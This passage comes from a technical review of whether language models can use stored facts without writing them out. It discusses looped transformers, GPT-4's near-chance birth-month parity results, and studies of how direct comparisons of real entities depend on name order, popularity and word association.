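*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models can learn to follow longer chains of facts silently, but that the training data they need grows exponentially with the number of lookups, according to a summary in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). The latter paper finds that models generalize only to entities that appeared in combined questions during training. Comparing two people should avoid much of the increase in training data, because neither lookup depends on the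 other's result.

Model size can also be a limit. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes to infer missing links in networks of invented facts. They estimate that a model of the best size can reason reliably over at most about 0.008 bits of information per parameter. If a similar limit applies to comparison, a model could be large enough to store everyone's major but too small to learn to compare them.

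All these models learned their facts in controlled training, usually from scratch. Abramov and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model might grok sooner because it has already learned many useful patterns, but they leave testing this to future work.

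## Does running the same layers repeatedly help?

If a model recalls Anya's birth month in a later layer than the ones that hold the parity rule, one remedy is to feed the month back into the first layer without writing it out. A looped transformer can do this by running the question through its layers, then passing the resulting vectors through the same layers several more times before it produces a token.

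Let h⁽⁰⁾ be the vectors for the tokens of the question, and let f be the whole stack of layers with its parameters. Each loop computes

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

A 4-layer model that runs its layers 8 times does as much computation as an ordinary 32-layer transformer of the same width, but has only 4 layers' worth of parameters. All 8 loops happen within one forward pass, so the model still answers without chain-of-thought.

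Suppose the month reaches the last position in layer 10 of 12, but the parity rule is in layer 3. A looped transformer feeds the month back into layer 1 at the start of the second loop, so layer 3 can then apply the rule to it. A loop also passes on the full vector at every position, so it can carry both people's months at once in a comparison.

This works only if layer 3 can recognize the month in layer 12's output, which may differ from the vector for the written word "October". A model normally has to learn this in training. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026), simply repeating layers of already-trained models lowered average accuracy by nearly 18 points at six repetitions. A more careful method gained at most 2.6 points on hard knowledge questions.

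Some looped models always run the same number of loops, while others decide when to stop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro, a family of pretrained looped models with an exit gate. After loop t, the gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping there if the model hasn't stopped already. The total probability of having stopped by loop n is

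1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

The model stops once this total reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.7 the model stops after the third loop.

If late recall is the obstacle, looping should help a model use its facts without increasing the number it can store. Testing this requires comparing the looped model with two ordinary models. The first has the same layers but runs them only once, so it has the same number of parameters and does less computation. The second has enough extra layers to match the looped model's computation, which gives it more parameters. A looped model that beats only the first may simply be benefiting from greater depth.

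### Storing facts and using them

Zhu and colleagues used invented biographies like Anya's to measure how much information models store. They trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, and estimated how much each model had stored from the probability it gave to the right names and attributes. Models with four loops and models without looping both stored about 2 bits per parameter. One person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits, so they take up roughly 24 parameters with or without the four loops.

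To test the use of stored knowledge, Zhu and colleagues used a task called Mano, which consists of arithmetic modulo 23. An item might be

+ × 5 7 − 4 9

Each operator comes before the two things it combines, so this means (5 × 7) + (4 − 9). The result is 30, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23, and the model must answer "7" with no written steps. It has to learn the arithmetic tables modulo 23, work out the structure of the expression and combine the results.

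The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of operations in the expression, for the best of three runs. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Layers × loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
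| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Looping layers always gave better results than running the same layers once. Three layers looped four times also did much better than twelve separate layers on the longest expressions, with a quarter of the layer parameters, so greater depth can't be the whole reason for the improvement. But six layers looped twice had no such advantage over twelve separate layers, and did worse on expressions with 16 operations.

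*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Mamba, which replaces attention with a state that it updates token by token. On 24 operations, four layers scored 7.5% without looping and 99.35% when looped six times. Twelve layers looped twice scored 38.4%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested three-hop questions about 500 invented people, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of someone's friend. They trained six-layer models on 2.5% to 25% of the 800,000 possible questions and tested them on 3,000 others. Models with more loops needed fewer training questions and learned faster from the same questions.

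The equal-compute comparison is weaker here. With four loops, the six-layer model beat an ordinary 24-layer model, but with 120,000 training questions the 24-layer model did no better than an ordinary six-layer one. Zhu and colleagues suspect that chance or poor tuning of the larger model explains this result, and they call for further experiments.

### Why looped models need fewer examples

One possible explanation for these gains is that looped models can compute things that ordinary models can't. Zhu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the task of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network, where part of the network is in the prompt and the rest is in the parameters. Each loop joins known routes end to end, which doubles the length of route the model can cover, so if the longest necessary route has D links, the model needs about 1 + log₂ D loops. The proof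 uses a simplified transformer, with attention in both directions and an artificial threshold in place of the usual normalization.

But the researchers caution that this result doesn't explain why looped models need fewer training examples than ordinary models with the same amount of computation. The theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not how easily training finds them. The researchers conjecture that sharing layers leaves fewer possible solutions to search through. An ordinary model may have to learn the same step separately at several depths, while a looped model can learn it once.

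If so, looping could help even a model that already has enough layers, because its upper layers would no longer need their own copy of the parity rule.

Zhu and colleagues look for the same effect in Ouro's answers to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Between the first and fourth loops, accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics, but only from 36% to 39% in "global facts". They conclude that looping mainly improves reasoning rather than recall.

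The pattern is less clear across the full list of subjects. Accuracy rose from 44% to 82% in high school geography and from 39% to 80% in government and politics, but by only nine points in abstract algebra. These scores also come from stopping a four-loop model early, and that model may not have finished recalling facts by the end of the first loop.

### Combining facts for the first time

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, ran a stricter test. They reused the set-up of Wang and colleagues' two-hop grokking experiment, with 5% of the facts left out of every two-hop training question. Each test question combined two of these held-out facts, so the model had to know both facts but had never practised combining either one with another fact.

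A four-layer model without looping failed completely on such questions, but the same layers learned to answer them when they ran two, four or eight times. With four loops, the model needed about 2,000 passes through the training data, compared with 7,000 for two loops, and it finished training sooner. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as four layers looped twice, never scored above zero.

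The model first memorized its training questions, then learned to answer new questions about facts it had practised combining, and only much later learned to answer questions about the held-out facts. Looping therefore didn't remove the need for long training.

To see why the ordinary model failed, Kohli and colleagues disrupted the first lookup, restored the correct vector one layer at a time, and measured how much the answer recovered. They also read the vectors with the logit lens. For facts that the ordinary model had practised combining, the intermediate entity appeared around layer 5 of 8. For held-out facts, it appeared only at layer 7 or later, and the answer never appeared. In the looped model, the first loop found the intermediate entity, and the next loop could use the same layers for the second lookup.

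Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* that later loops use what earlier ones recall. In one of Kohli's models, they replaced the part of a vector that represented an intermediate entity with the corresponding part from another question. The later entities and the final answer changed accordingly. When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity by a different route, the model still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases.

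Pretrained models show some evidence of the same division of labour. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) gave Ouro short scenes that said which box each person had and what colour was in each box. After one loop, the two sizes of Ouro answered at least 95% of one-step questions correctly, but only 58% and 65% of two-step questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?". By the third loop, accuracy on the two-step questions had risen to 94% and 99.5%.

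Mu and Wang then copied the third loop's attention queries, which determine what the last position attends to, into the first loop. This corrected 90% and 97% of the answers that the model had got wrong after one loop and right after three. But all the facts were in the prompt, and on natural questions the effect was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one.

### More loops than in training

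A looped model can also run more loops when answering than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues tested this with longer chains of facts, adding one more lookup each time the model reached 95% accuracy. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 lookups, and with extra loops at test time it could answer questions with up to 24. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops.

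Ordinary models with up to 24 layers didn't generalize to chains longer than the training chains. Deeper models outperformed shallower ones only on chain lengths included in training.

An earlier version of the experiment seemed to show much more. Models trained on chains of up to 40 lookups did well on chains of 80, but they could often infer the answer from just the last few relations in the question. Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the data so that each relation paired every entity with a different one, which removed the shortcut.

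Extra loops can also make a model's answers worse. In Kohli's models, the margin between the right answer and its strongest competitor rose to a peak and then fell as the loops continued. Ouro's larger reasoning model scored 76% on a set of olympiad problems with the four loops used in training, but only 39% with eight.

The benefits also depended on the parameters' starting values. Kohli and colleagues chose values that made each loop initially leave the vectors unchanged. When they instead used standard starting values and trained the same five-loop model five times, one run gained nothing from extra loops, and three got worse when the loops continued for too long.

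For Anya's question, the ability to follow 24 lookups is beside the point, because one extra loop should be enough to apply the rule.

### Repeated computation or room for facts

Reusing layers saves parameters, but a model needs parameters to store facts. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in models of about 200 million parameters trained on web text. The researchers let each of 12 layers repeat up to three times. They also added memory banks, which use about 10 million parameters to store vectors that the layers can look up.

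They scored commonsense questions by accuracy and maths by bits per byte, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct text.

| Model | Commonsense accuracy (%) | Maths (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 47.7 | 2.163 |
| Looped, 12 layers | 50.1 | 1.687 |
| Ordinary, 36 layers | 52.3 | 1.801 |
| Looped with memory, 12 layers | 51.1 | 1.616 |
| Ordinary, 36 wider layers | 53.5 | 1.761 |

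The looped model did better at maths than the ordinary model with three times as many layers, but worse on commonsense questions, which rely more on stored knowledge. Adding memory narrowed this gap slightly. The table shows results from the best of three settings for memory access at the start of training. With the other two, the model scored 47.2% and 48.1% on commonsense questions, below the looped model without memory.

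Zhu and colleagues found a similar drawback in their own small models. They compared looped models with ordinary models that ran the same number of layers without reusing any. The ordinary models always had a higher average score across six general tests. With four loops, the gap ranged from 3.9 points for the smallest models to 2.5 for the largest.

However, Frey's experiment doesn't test the remedy for late recall. Each layer repeats its own work before passing the result upward, so a fact that first appears in layer 11 never returns to layer 3. The gains in maths must come from something else. They are also only increases in the probability of the correct text, since Frey and colleagues didn't measure accuracy in maths.

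### How close are these tasks to Anya's question?

Mano is the task least like classifying or comparing stored facts. All the numbers are in the question, so it tests the use of stored rules rather than stored facts about a person. The biography models had little trouble applying a rule to a month once the month was written down.

Two-hop questions are closer to the parity test, since we can treat Anya's question as a chain from Anya to October to even. But the two tests differ in which link is new. In Kohli's test, the fact for the second lookup has never appeared in a combination. In the parity test, only the link from Anya to October is new to such questions, because the model has been trained to classify October for hundreds of other people. Ordinary transformers can learn to use a new fact for the first lookup, so looping's clearest success may fix a failure that parity questions don't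 involve.

Kohli's finding about timing is more relevant. The ordinary model recalled facts later in its computation if it had never practised combining them, and a model has had no such practice with a held-out person's birth month. Comparisons need a loop less, because Wang's ordinary model learned to compare facts it had never practised comparing.

There appears to be no published test of a looped model on the biography questions about parity, the luckiness of majors or comparisons between two people. The closest work is by Massoli and colleagues, who trained looped models on the biographies of up to 100,000 people and fitted a simple readout at each depth to find when the facts became available.

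Looping didn't guarantee that any loops would be left for using the facts after recalling them. With 100,000 people, a four-loop model needed about 3.8 loops before the readout reached 95% of its final performance. An eight-loop model of the same size needed about 6.7, so recall took up most of the extra loops. Relative to their total depth, the looped models still reached half of their final performance earlier than ordinary models that ran as many layers.

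The delay arose because training required these models to produce the right attribute only after the last loop. When Massoli and colleagues trained them to produce it after every loop, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was available after the first loop. A looped model trained this way would have several loops left to classify October. If its layers had already learned parity from written hints, they could apply the same rule to the recalled month. Practice with hints should then improve direct answers much more than it did in Allen-Zhu and Li's ordinary models.

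## Do large pretrained models use the facts they know when they compare real entities?

The biography models and most of the looped models learned about invented people in controlled training. Large pretrained models learn about real people, rivers and cities from the internet, and tests on those facts show how well the models compare them without special practice. Their answers are usually better than chance, but often less accurate than the answers you would get by asking the model for the two numbers and comparing them yourself.

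### GPT-4 and famous people's birthdays

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 on people from WikiBio, a collection of 582,659 Wikipedia biographies. They kept the 33,617 people whose entries gave full dates of birth and death, a birthplace and an occupation. From these, they chose the 4,779 whose birth dates GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, could give correctly. GPT-4 scored 99% on recalling these dates, with half marks for partly correct answers.

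They then told GPT-4 to answer "yes or no concisely", so that it couldn't write the dates first. One question gave a person's name, occupation, city and year of birth, and asked whether the birth month was even. The other asked whether one person was born earlier than another and gave each person's occupation and city, but not their year of birth.

| Question | GPT-4 correct (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
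| Even birth month | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Born earlier, both born 1900–1910 | 52.3 | 54.5 |
| Born earlier, both born 1900–1950 | 71.1 | 51.0 |
| Born earlier, any years | 81.6 | 50.0 |

GPT-4 did no better than chance at judging parity. It was wrong 48.5% of the time and replied that it didn't know in the remaining cases. With 4,779 people, chance alone could move the score by about 1.4 points either way. The much smaller biography model learned to judge parity well after enough fine-tuning, so GPT-4's score reflects a general model's default performance, not what it could have learned with training.

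Ambiguous wording may explain some errors of this kind. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) gives examples in which GPT-4 was asked whether celebrities were born on an "even day". It replied that Barack Obama's birthday, August 4, was an even date but an odd day, so it may have been using another meaning of "day". But it also answered "No" for Kanye West and then gave his birthday as June 8, "which is an even day". A clearer version of the Obama question, about the day of the month, still got a wrong answer. "Even month" is less ambiguous, so wording is unlikely to account for a score of 50.7%.

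GPT-4 was better at comparing birth dates, except when both people were born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the difference comes from how many relevant examples its training data contained. A simpler explanation is that birth dates in the 1900–1910 group are closer together. If births are spread evenly over each period, two people born in 1900–1910 are less than four years apart on average, compared with 17 years for 1900–1950.

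In the longer period, a rough idea of when people lived is enough to answer many of the comparisons. Someone who knew only which half of the period each person was born in would be certain about half of the pairs and could guess the rest, for a score of 75%. GPT-4 scored 71.1%, although it could give nearly all the exact dates when asked. The occupations and cities in the question may also have given it clues about when the people lived.

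The 54.5% baseline suggests another small problem. It equals 6/11, which is the score for always answering "No" if grading compares only birth years and counts "No" as correct when the years match. If Allen-Zhu and Li graded GPT-4's answers the same way, they would have marked "Yes" wrong for some pairs born in the same year, even when the first person was born earlier that year. This could affect about one pair in 22, so correcting it would not turn 52.3% into a good score.

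Allen-Zhu and Li present the GPT-4 test only as an illustration, because they couldn't see the model's training data. They add in their conference version that similar failures persisted in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in October 2024, and later in Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7. For these models they give individual examples or a general statement, not error rates, so it isn't clear how common the failures were.

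### Direct comparisons and the model's own numbers

A more systematic test asks a model to compare two entities, asks separately for the number that belongs to each, and checks whether the answers agree. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, did this with ten attributes:

- atomic numbers of elements
- heights of buildings
- populations of cities
- populations of countries
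- elevations of mountains
- heat ratings of chili peppers
- social media followers of people
- lengths of rivers
- capacities of stadiums
- student numbers at universities

The values came from Wikidata, a public database. Most attributes had about 1,000 entities, chosen from the most popular, though there were only 118 elements and 45 peppers. For each attribute, the researchers split the entities into a lower and an upper half by value, then paired every entity with a random partner from each half. This gave a mix of close and easy comparisons. They expected the models to rely little on memorized answers, since most of these pairs aren't compared directly anywhere on the web.

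They tested ten open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) families. Each pair appeared in twelve prompts. Three wordings asked which entity had the larger value, three asked which had the smaller, and they used each wording with the names in both orders. They told the models to reply with only a name.

The researchers also asked for each entity's number in three different wordings and kept the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. They could then calculate three measures:

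- **Pairwise accuracy** is how often the direct comparison is correct.
- **Internal consistency** is how often the direct comparison agrees with the order of the model's own numbers.
- **Numerical accuracy** is how often the order of those numbers is correct.

For example, Qwen3 32B gave the elevation of Mount Davis as 2,160 metres and that of Grand Colombier as 1,686 metres. The true figures are 979 and 1,534, so its numbers put the mountains in the wrong order. If it then answers that Mount Davis is lower, its comparison is correct but inconsistent with its numbers.

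Numerical accuracy was substantially higher than pairwise accuracy for every model. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparison, even though ranking the entities by the models' own numbers would have been more accurate.

The three measures also show how often the numbers would have corrected a wrong answer. Write n for numerical accuracy, p for pairwise accuracy and c for internal consistency. When the two methods disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the share of comparisons in which the numbers are right and the direct answer is wrong is

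((1 − c) + (n − p)) / 2

In a hypothetical example, a model has a numerical accuracy of 80%, a pairwise accuracy of 65% and an internal consistency of 65%. The two methods disagree in 35% of comparisons. Only the numbers are right in 25% of all comparisons, and only the direct answer is right in 10%, so using the numbers instead of the direct answer would raise accuracy by 15 points.

Some details of the method favour the numerical answers over the direct comparisons. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth, because models sometimes included a year or several units. They also kept only the most confident of three numerical answers, but averaged accuracy over all twelve direct comparisons. A majority vote over the twelve would have cancelled much of the effect of name order and might have narrowed the accuracy gap.

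Larger models were better at direct comparison, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models. Llama 3 8B's accuracy may be inflated, because Lehmann and colleagues dropped comparisons in which a model gave no usable answer. Llama 3 8B failed to give a number in 11.4% of cases on average, and in 47.6% for one attribute, so the remaining cases may have involved facts it had learned better. Mistral 7B failed in only 0.8% of cases.

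The ten attributes that the paper analyses don't include people's dates of birth, the attribute closest to Anya's birthday, although the appendix lists keywords and numbers of comparisons for it.

### Order, popularity and word association

If the models' own numbers don't determine their comparisons, something else must influence them. Lehmann and colleagues tested three surface cues, which are features that can suggest an answer without the relevant numbers.

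The first is the order of the names in the question. The second is popularity, measured by page views, since a model might pick the more famous of two cities as the larger. The third is word association. For rivers, the researchers took five words linked with great length or size, such as "longest" and "deep", and five with the opposite meaning, such as "shortest" and "narrow". They used an existing set of word vectors, in which words with related meanings or uses are near each other.

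If v⁺ is the average vector of the "large" words, v⁻ that of the "small" words and e the vector of an entity's name, the association score is

cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻)

This score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it is higher when the name lies further in the "large" direction. It can be badly misleading. For example, it is higher for the Red Fort in Delhi, at 33 metres, than for the Colonius tower in Cologne, at 266 metres.

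These cues are often useful. The more popular country had the larger population in 68% of pairs, and the more popular city did in 63%, so a model that picks the more popular country could appear to have learned the populations. But the more popular element had the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the most familiar.

To separate cues from knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues built a balanced subset of the comparisons. They recorded whether each of the three cues pointed to the right answer and whether the model's own numbers did, which gives 16 possible combinations. For each wording of the question, they counted the cases in the rarest combination and sampled that many from each of the others. Each cue was then right half of the time, regardless of whether the other cues or the model's numbers were right.

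This discarded a lot of data. For Qwen3 32B, 6,912 of 21,258 comparisons of buildings remained, and for Llama 3 1B, only 90 of 2,812 comparisons of elements remained. Ninety cases can't be divided equally among 16 combinations, so the balance in that set can't have been exact.

The researchers then calculated a risk ratio for each cue F:

RR = P(correct | F points to the right answer) / P(correct | F points to the wrong answer)

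A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. If a model is right 80% of the time when the larger entity is in its preferred position and 40% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 2. Qwen3 1.7B had a ratio of almost 2 for the order of the names, so swapping them could nearly double or halve its accuracy.

Order was the strongest of the three cues in every model. In most small and medium-sized models, it mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. In the largest models, the ratio for the model's own numbers reached about 1.5.

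The order result is particularly convincing because the researchers asked about the same pairs in both orders, while the other cues could be proxies for something unmeasured. Lehmann and colleagues point out that comparing ratios between models is unreliable. A gain of 10 points gives a ratio of 1.25 if accuracy starts at 40%, but only 1.125 if it starts at 80%. Comparing the cues within one model is safer.

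In a newer study, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked at popularity in multiple-choice questions instead of numerical comparisons. They kept each question and its right answer fixed but varied how famous the wrong options were. In the hardest version, all the wrong options were more famous than the right one. For one model, they report a correlation of −0.89 between answering correctly and choosing a popular option.

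That correlation is weak evidence of the model's preferences, because the right answer was always the least famous option. The change in accuracy is more informative. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Famous wrong options thus modestly lowered the larger models' accuracy and had no clear effect on the smaller model's. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

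### Predicting which entity a model will choose

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict the models' choices from the surface cues alone. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method for predicting one of two outcomes:

P(model chooses the first entity) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁F + b₂A))

F is 1 if the first entity is more popular and 0 otherwise, and A is defined the same way for word association. The constant b₀ captures any general preference for the first or second name. The researchers fitted b₀, b₁ and b₂ to the models' past choices, separately for each model, attribute and wording, and tested the formula on comparisons left out of the fitting.

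For the smallest models, the formula predicted the model's choice better than the model's own numbers did. But it was right only about 59% of the time for Llama 3 1B and 60% for OLMo 2 1B, so those models' own numbers must have been poor predictors. The formula did best for Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 7B, at 69% and 70%. For the largest models, it was right 64–65% of the time, and their own numbers predicted the choice better.

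This comparison slightly favors the formula, because it can adjust to a preference for the first name and the rule based on the model's numbers can't. Adding those numbers to the formula as another input would show how much each source contributes.

When the numbers and the cues point to the same answer, it is hard to tell which the model used. The researchers reran these cases with the order of the names swapped. In the larger models, about half of the cases still fit both explanations. In about 30%, the model kept its choice even though the formula now predicted the other entity, so order wasn't decisive. The smaller models more often switched to the other entity, as the formula predicted.

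The researchers then asked what separates the comparisons in which a model followed its numbers from those in which it followed the cues. They used only cases where the two disagreed and the choice matched one of them. For each property of a pair, such as how far apart its two numbers were, they calculated Cohen's d:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ

Here μ₁ is the average when the model followed its numbers, μ₂ is the average when it followed the cues, and σ is the typical spread within the two groups. A value of 0.5 means the averages differ by half that spread.

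For the gap between the model's two numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale, d rose from about 0.04 in the 1B models to 0.79 in the 32B models. The largest models therefore followed their numbers mainly when the numbers were far apart, while the gap made almost no difference to the smallest models. The largest models also tended to follow their numbers when they were more accurate and varied less across wordings of the question.

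Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models compare better because they are better at choosing when to rely on their knowledge. This fits the finding that the numbers larger models give aren't always better. However, the analysis is descriptive and doesn't show that a model makes this choice.

### Comparing after thinking

The three Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. With this mode on and a limit of 1,024 new tokens, pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points on average, and internal consistency rose by nearly as much. The effects of order, popularity and word association became negligible in the two larger models, but order still had a strong effect in Qwen3 1.7B.

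These gains are much smaller than those from hints in the biography experiments, where the models always wrote the relevant attribute first and usually got it right. Qwen3 often didn't have an accurate number to write. Lehmann and colleagues also read a sample of the reasoning and found that the model sometimes didn't try to recall a number or relied on arguments unrelated to the numbers. In many cases, it appeared to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

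Sometimes the model recalled different numbers while thinking. For the two mountains, Qwen3 32B gave heights of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier without thinking, but first recalled about 1,482 and 1,547 when it was thinking. It then correctly answered that Mount Davis was lower. The measure counts this answer as inconsistent because it disagrees with the heights given without thinking, even though it agrees with those in the reasoning.

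A chili pepper example shows the same thing. Without thinking, Qwen3 8B gave Dragon's Breath a heat rating of 1 million and Trinidad Scorpion Butch T one of 1.4 million. With thinking, it gave about 2.5 million and 1.4 million, which are close to the true values, and correctly chose Trinidad Scorpion Butch T as the milder pepper. A third example, about two rivers, also ends with a right answer that contradicts the wrong numbers given earlier.

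According to the appendix, thinking mainly changes which information the model relies on, not the quality of that information. These examples suggest that thinking also helps by improving recall, as Gekhman and colleagues found for questions about single facts. Checking each answer against the numbers in its own reasoning would separate the two effects and give a fairer measure of how consistent the models are when they think.

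### Numbers along a line

Research on the models' internal vectors suggests how they could compare two entities without producing either number as text. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) defines a representation as linear if one or a few directions in the vector space encode a numerical attribute, and as monotonic if the attribute rises or falls steadily along such a direction. The paper's example is Karl Popper's year of birth, 1902. On this account, his vector should lie further along the birth-year direction than that of someone born in 1850.

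The study finds such directions for several numerical attributes in several models, and reports that they consistently emerge during pretraining. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) argues that models also make their comparisons within these linear subspaces. This is a stronger claim, because a strong correlation between a direction and birth years shows that the model has the information, not that it uses it to compare people.

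If w is the direction and vₓ and vᵧ are the vectors of two people, the comparison needs only the sign of

w · vₓ − w · vᵧ

The same kind of linear readout could in principle rank two months in the biography model. It doesn't require exact numbers. If Popper's position on the line is slightly wrong, the model will still usually place him correctly relative to someone born fifty years earlier, but not someone born in 1903.

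A comparison of this kind could produce much of the behaviour that Lehmann and colleagues describe, without any choice between strategies. Suppose that a model chooses the first entity whenever

(q₁ − q₂) + b + ε > 0

where q₁ and q₂ are the true positions of the two entities on the line, b is a constant preference for the first name, and ε is random error with a standard deviation of 1. If b is 0.5 and the errors follow a normal distribution, accuracy depends on the gap between the entities as follows. The values are chosen for illustration and don't come from a measured model.

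| Gap between the entities | Correct if the larger is named first (%) | Correct if the larger is named second (%) | Average (%) | Risk ratio for order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.6 | 34.5 | 53.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 93.3 | 69.1 | 81.2 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 1.07 |

The preference for the first name is the same in every row, but it doubles accuracy for close pairs and has little effect on distant ones. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model uses its knowledge for easy pairs and falls back on name order for hard ones. If larger models had smaller errors, they would show this pattern more clearly, because the gap between the two entities would have more influence on their choices.

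The same account fits GPT-4's birth-date scores, which were near chance for people born within a decade of each other and much better over longer periods. It might also explain why a model can state numbers accurately but compare them badly. Writing a number gives the model a separate pass for each token, while a direct comparison may have to rely on an approximate position. Researchers could test this by measuring each entity's position on the line and checking whether it predicts the model's direct comparisons better than the stated numbers do.

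A line is much less useful for parity, because odd and even months would alternate along it, just as they would around a circle. Labeling every month before some point odd and every later month even would be right for at most seven of the twelve. GPT-4 could then encode roughly when in the year a birthday falls and still classify its month as odd or even barely better than chance. This is a conjecture, since nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's vectors, and a model may represent months quite differently from years.

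## How far can the newest models combine stored facts without writing them down?

GPT-4 scored at chance on birth months in 2023, and Allen-Zhu and Li gave no error rates for the later models they tried. Tests on chains of two or more facts cover newer models, including some released in 2026. These tests are only indirect evidence about Anya's question, because her second step applies a familiar rule, while in most chains the second step is another lookup.

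### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

Asked "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", a model could recall that she was born in 1984 and then recall the host of that year's Games. But it could also answer "United States" just because that name often appears near Johansson's. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 7,232 two-hop questions that excludes such shortcuts as far as possible.

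The researchers searched 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of them. They also left out questions that a model could answer without knowing the subject. By their standard, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed such shortcuts. A two-hop question counted towards a model's score only if the model knew both facts, so a low score can't be due to the model not knowing them.

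In a test of 41 models, the best answered over 80% of questions correctly when the intermediate fact was a country, as in questions about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. They answered 5–6% correctly when it was a year, as in questions about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. Larger models were only slightly better at answering directly, but much better when they could write out the steps.

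The country result is based on only 166 questions with a country as the intermediate fact, compared with 6,975 with a year. Still, it shows that models from 2024 could sometimes use a fact they had not written down. They might therefore have been able to classify universities by continent, for example, since a country's continent is at least as familiar as its anthem.

The year result looks worse for Anya's question, because a birth year and a birth month are parts of the same date. Suppose that a model can use a person's birth month in only 6% of cases, applies the parity rule correctly in those, and guesses in the rest. By the formula used earlier for relabelling, its accuracy would be

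0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.53

A score of 53% is hard to distinguish from guessing unless the model is tested on thousands of people, and GPT-4 scored 50.7%. But the models may have failed Yang's year questions at the second step instead. Few people could name the winner of the 1984 Nobel Prize in Literature, and a model that knows the name may be able to retrieve it only when the year is in the text. It is much easier to learn which of the twelve months are odd and which are even, so a model that failed the year questions for this reason could still classify months well.

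### Facts learned in fine-tuning

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* rules out memorized answers more strictly by teaching pretrained models invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (here, where Russ's spouse was born), answered both directly and with written steps. The other 243 pairs were for testing, so their training data included only the two separate facts.

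The models recalled the single facts and answered new two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. The researchers also measured answer probabilities for the two open models, which gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from another test question.

The researchers then tried to put the lookups in the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first fact of each pair and only higher layers on the second, but this didn't help. They point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so a bad order alone couldn't reduce accuracy to chance. Training the model to represent the intermediate person in layer 10 of 32 didn't help either.

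The models could combine two new facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine a new fact with one from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language.

If a pretrained model learned Anya's birthday in fine-tuning, the parity question would have the same form as the question about Kevin, because her birth month would be new to the model but October would be familiar. The failure with two invented facts is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on parity. Training on other people's months also gives the model practice at the second step.

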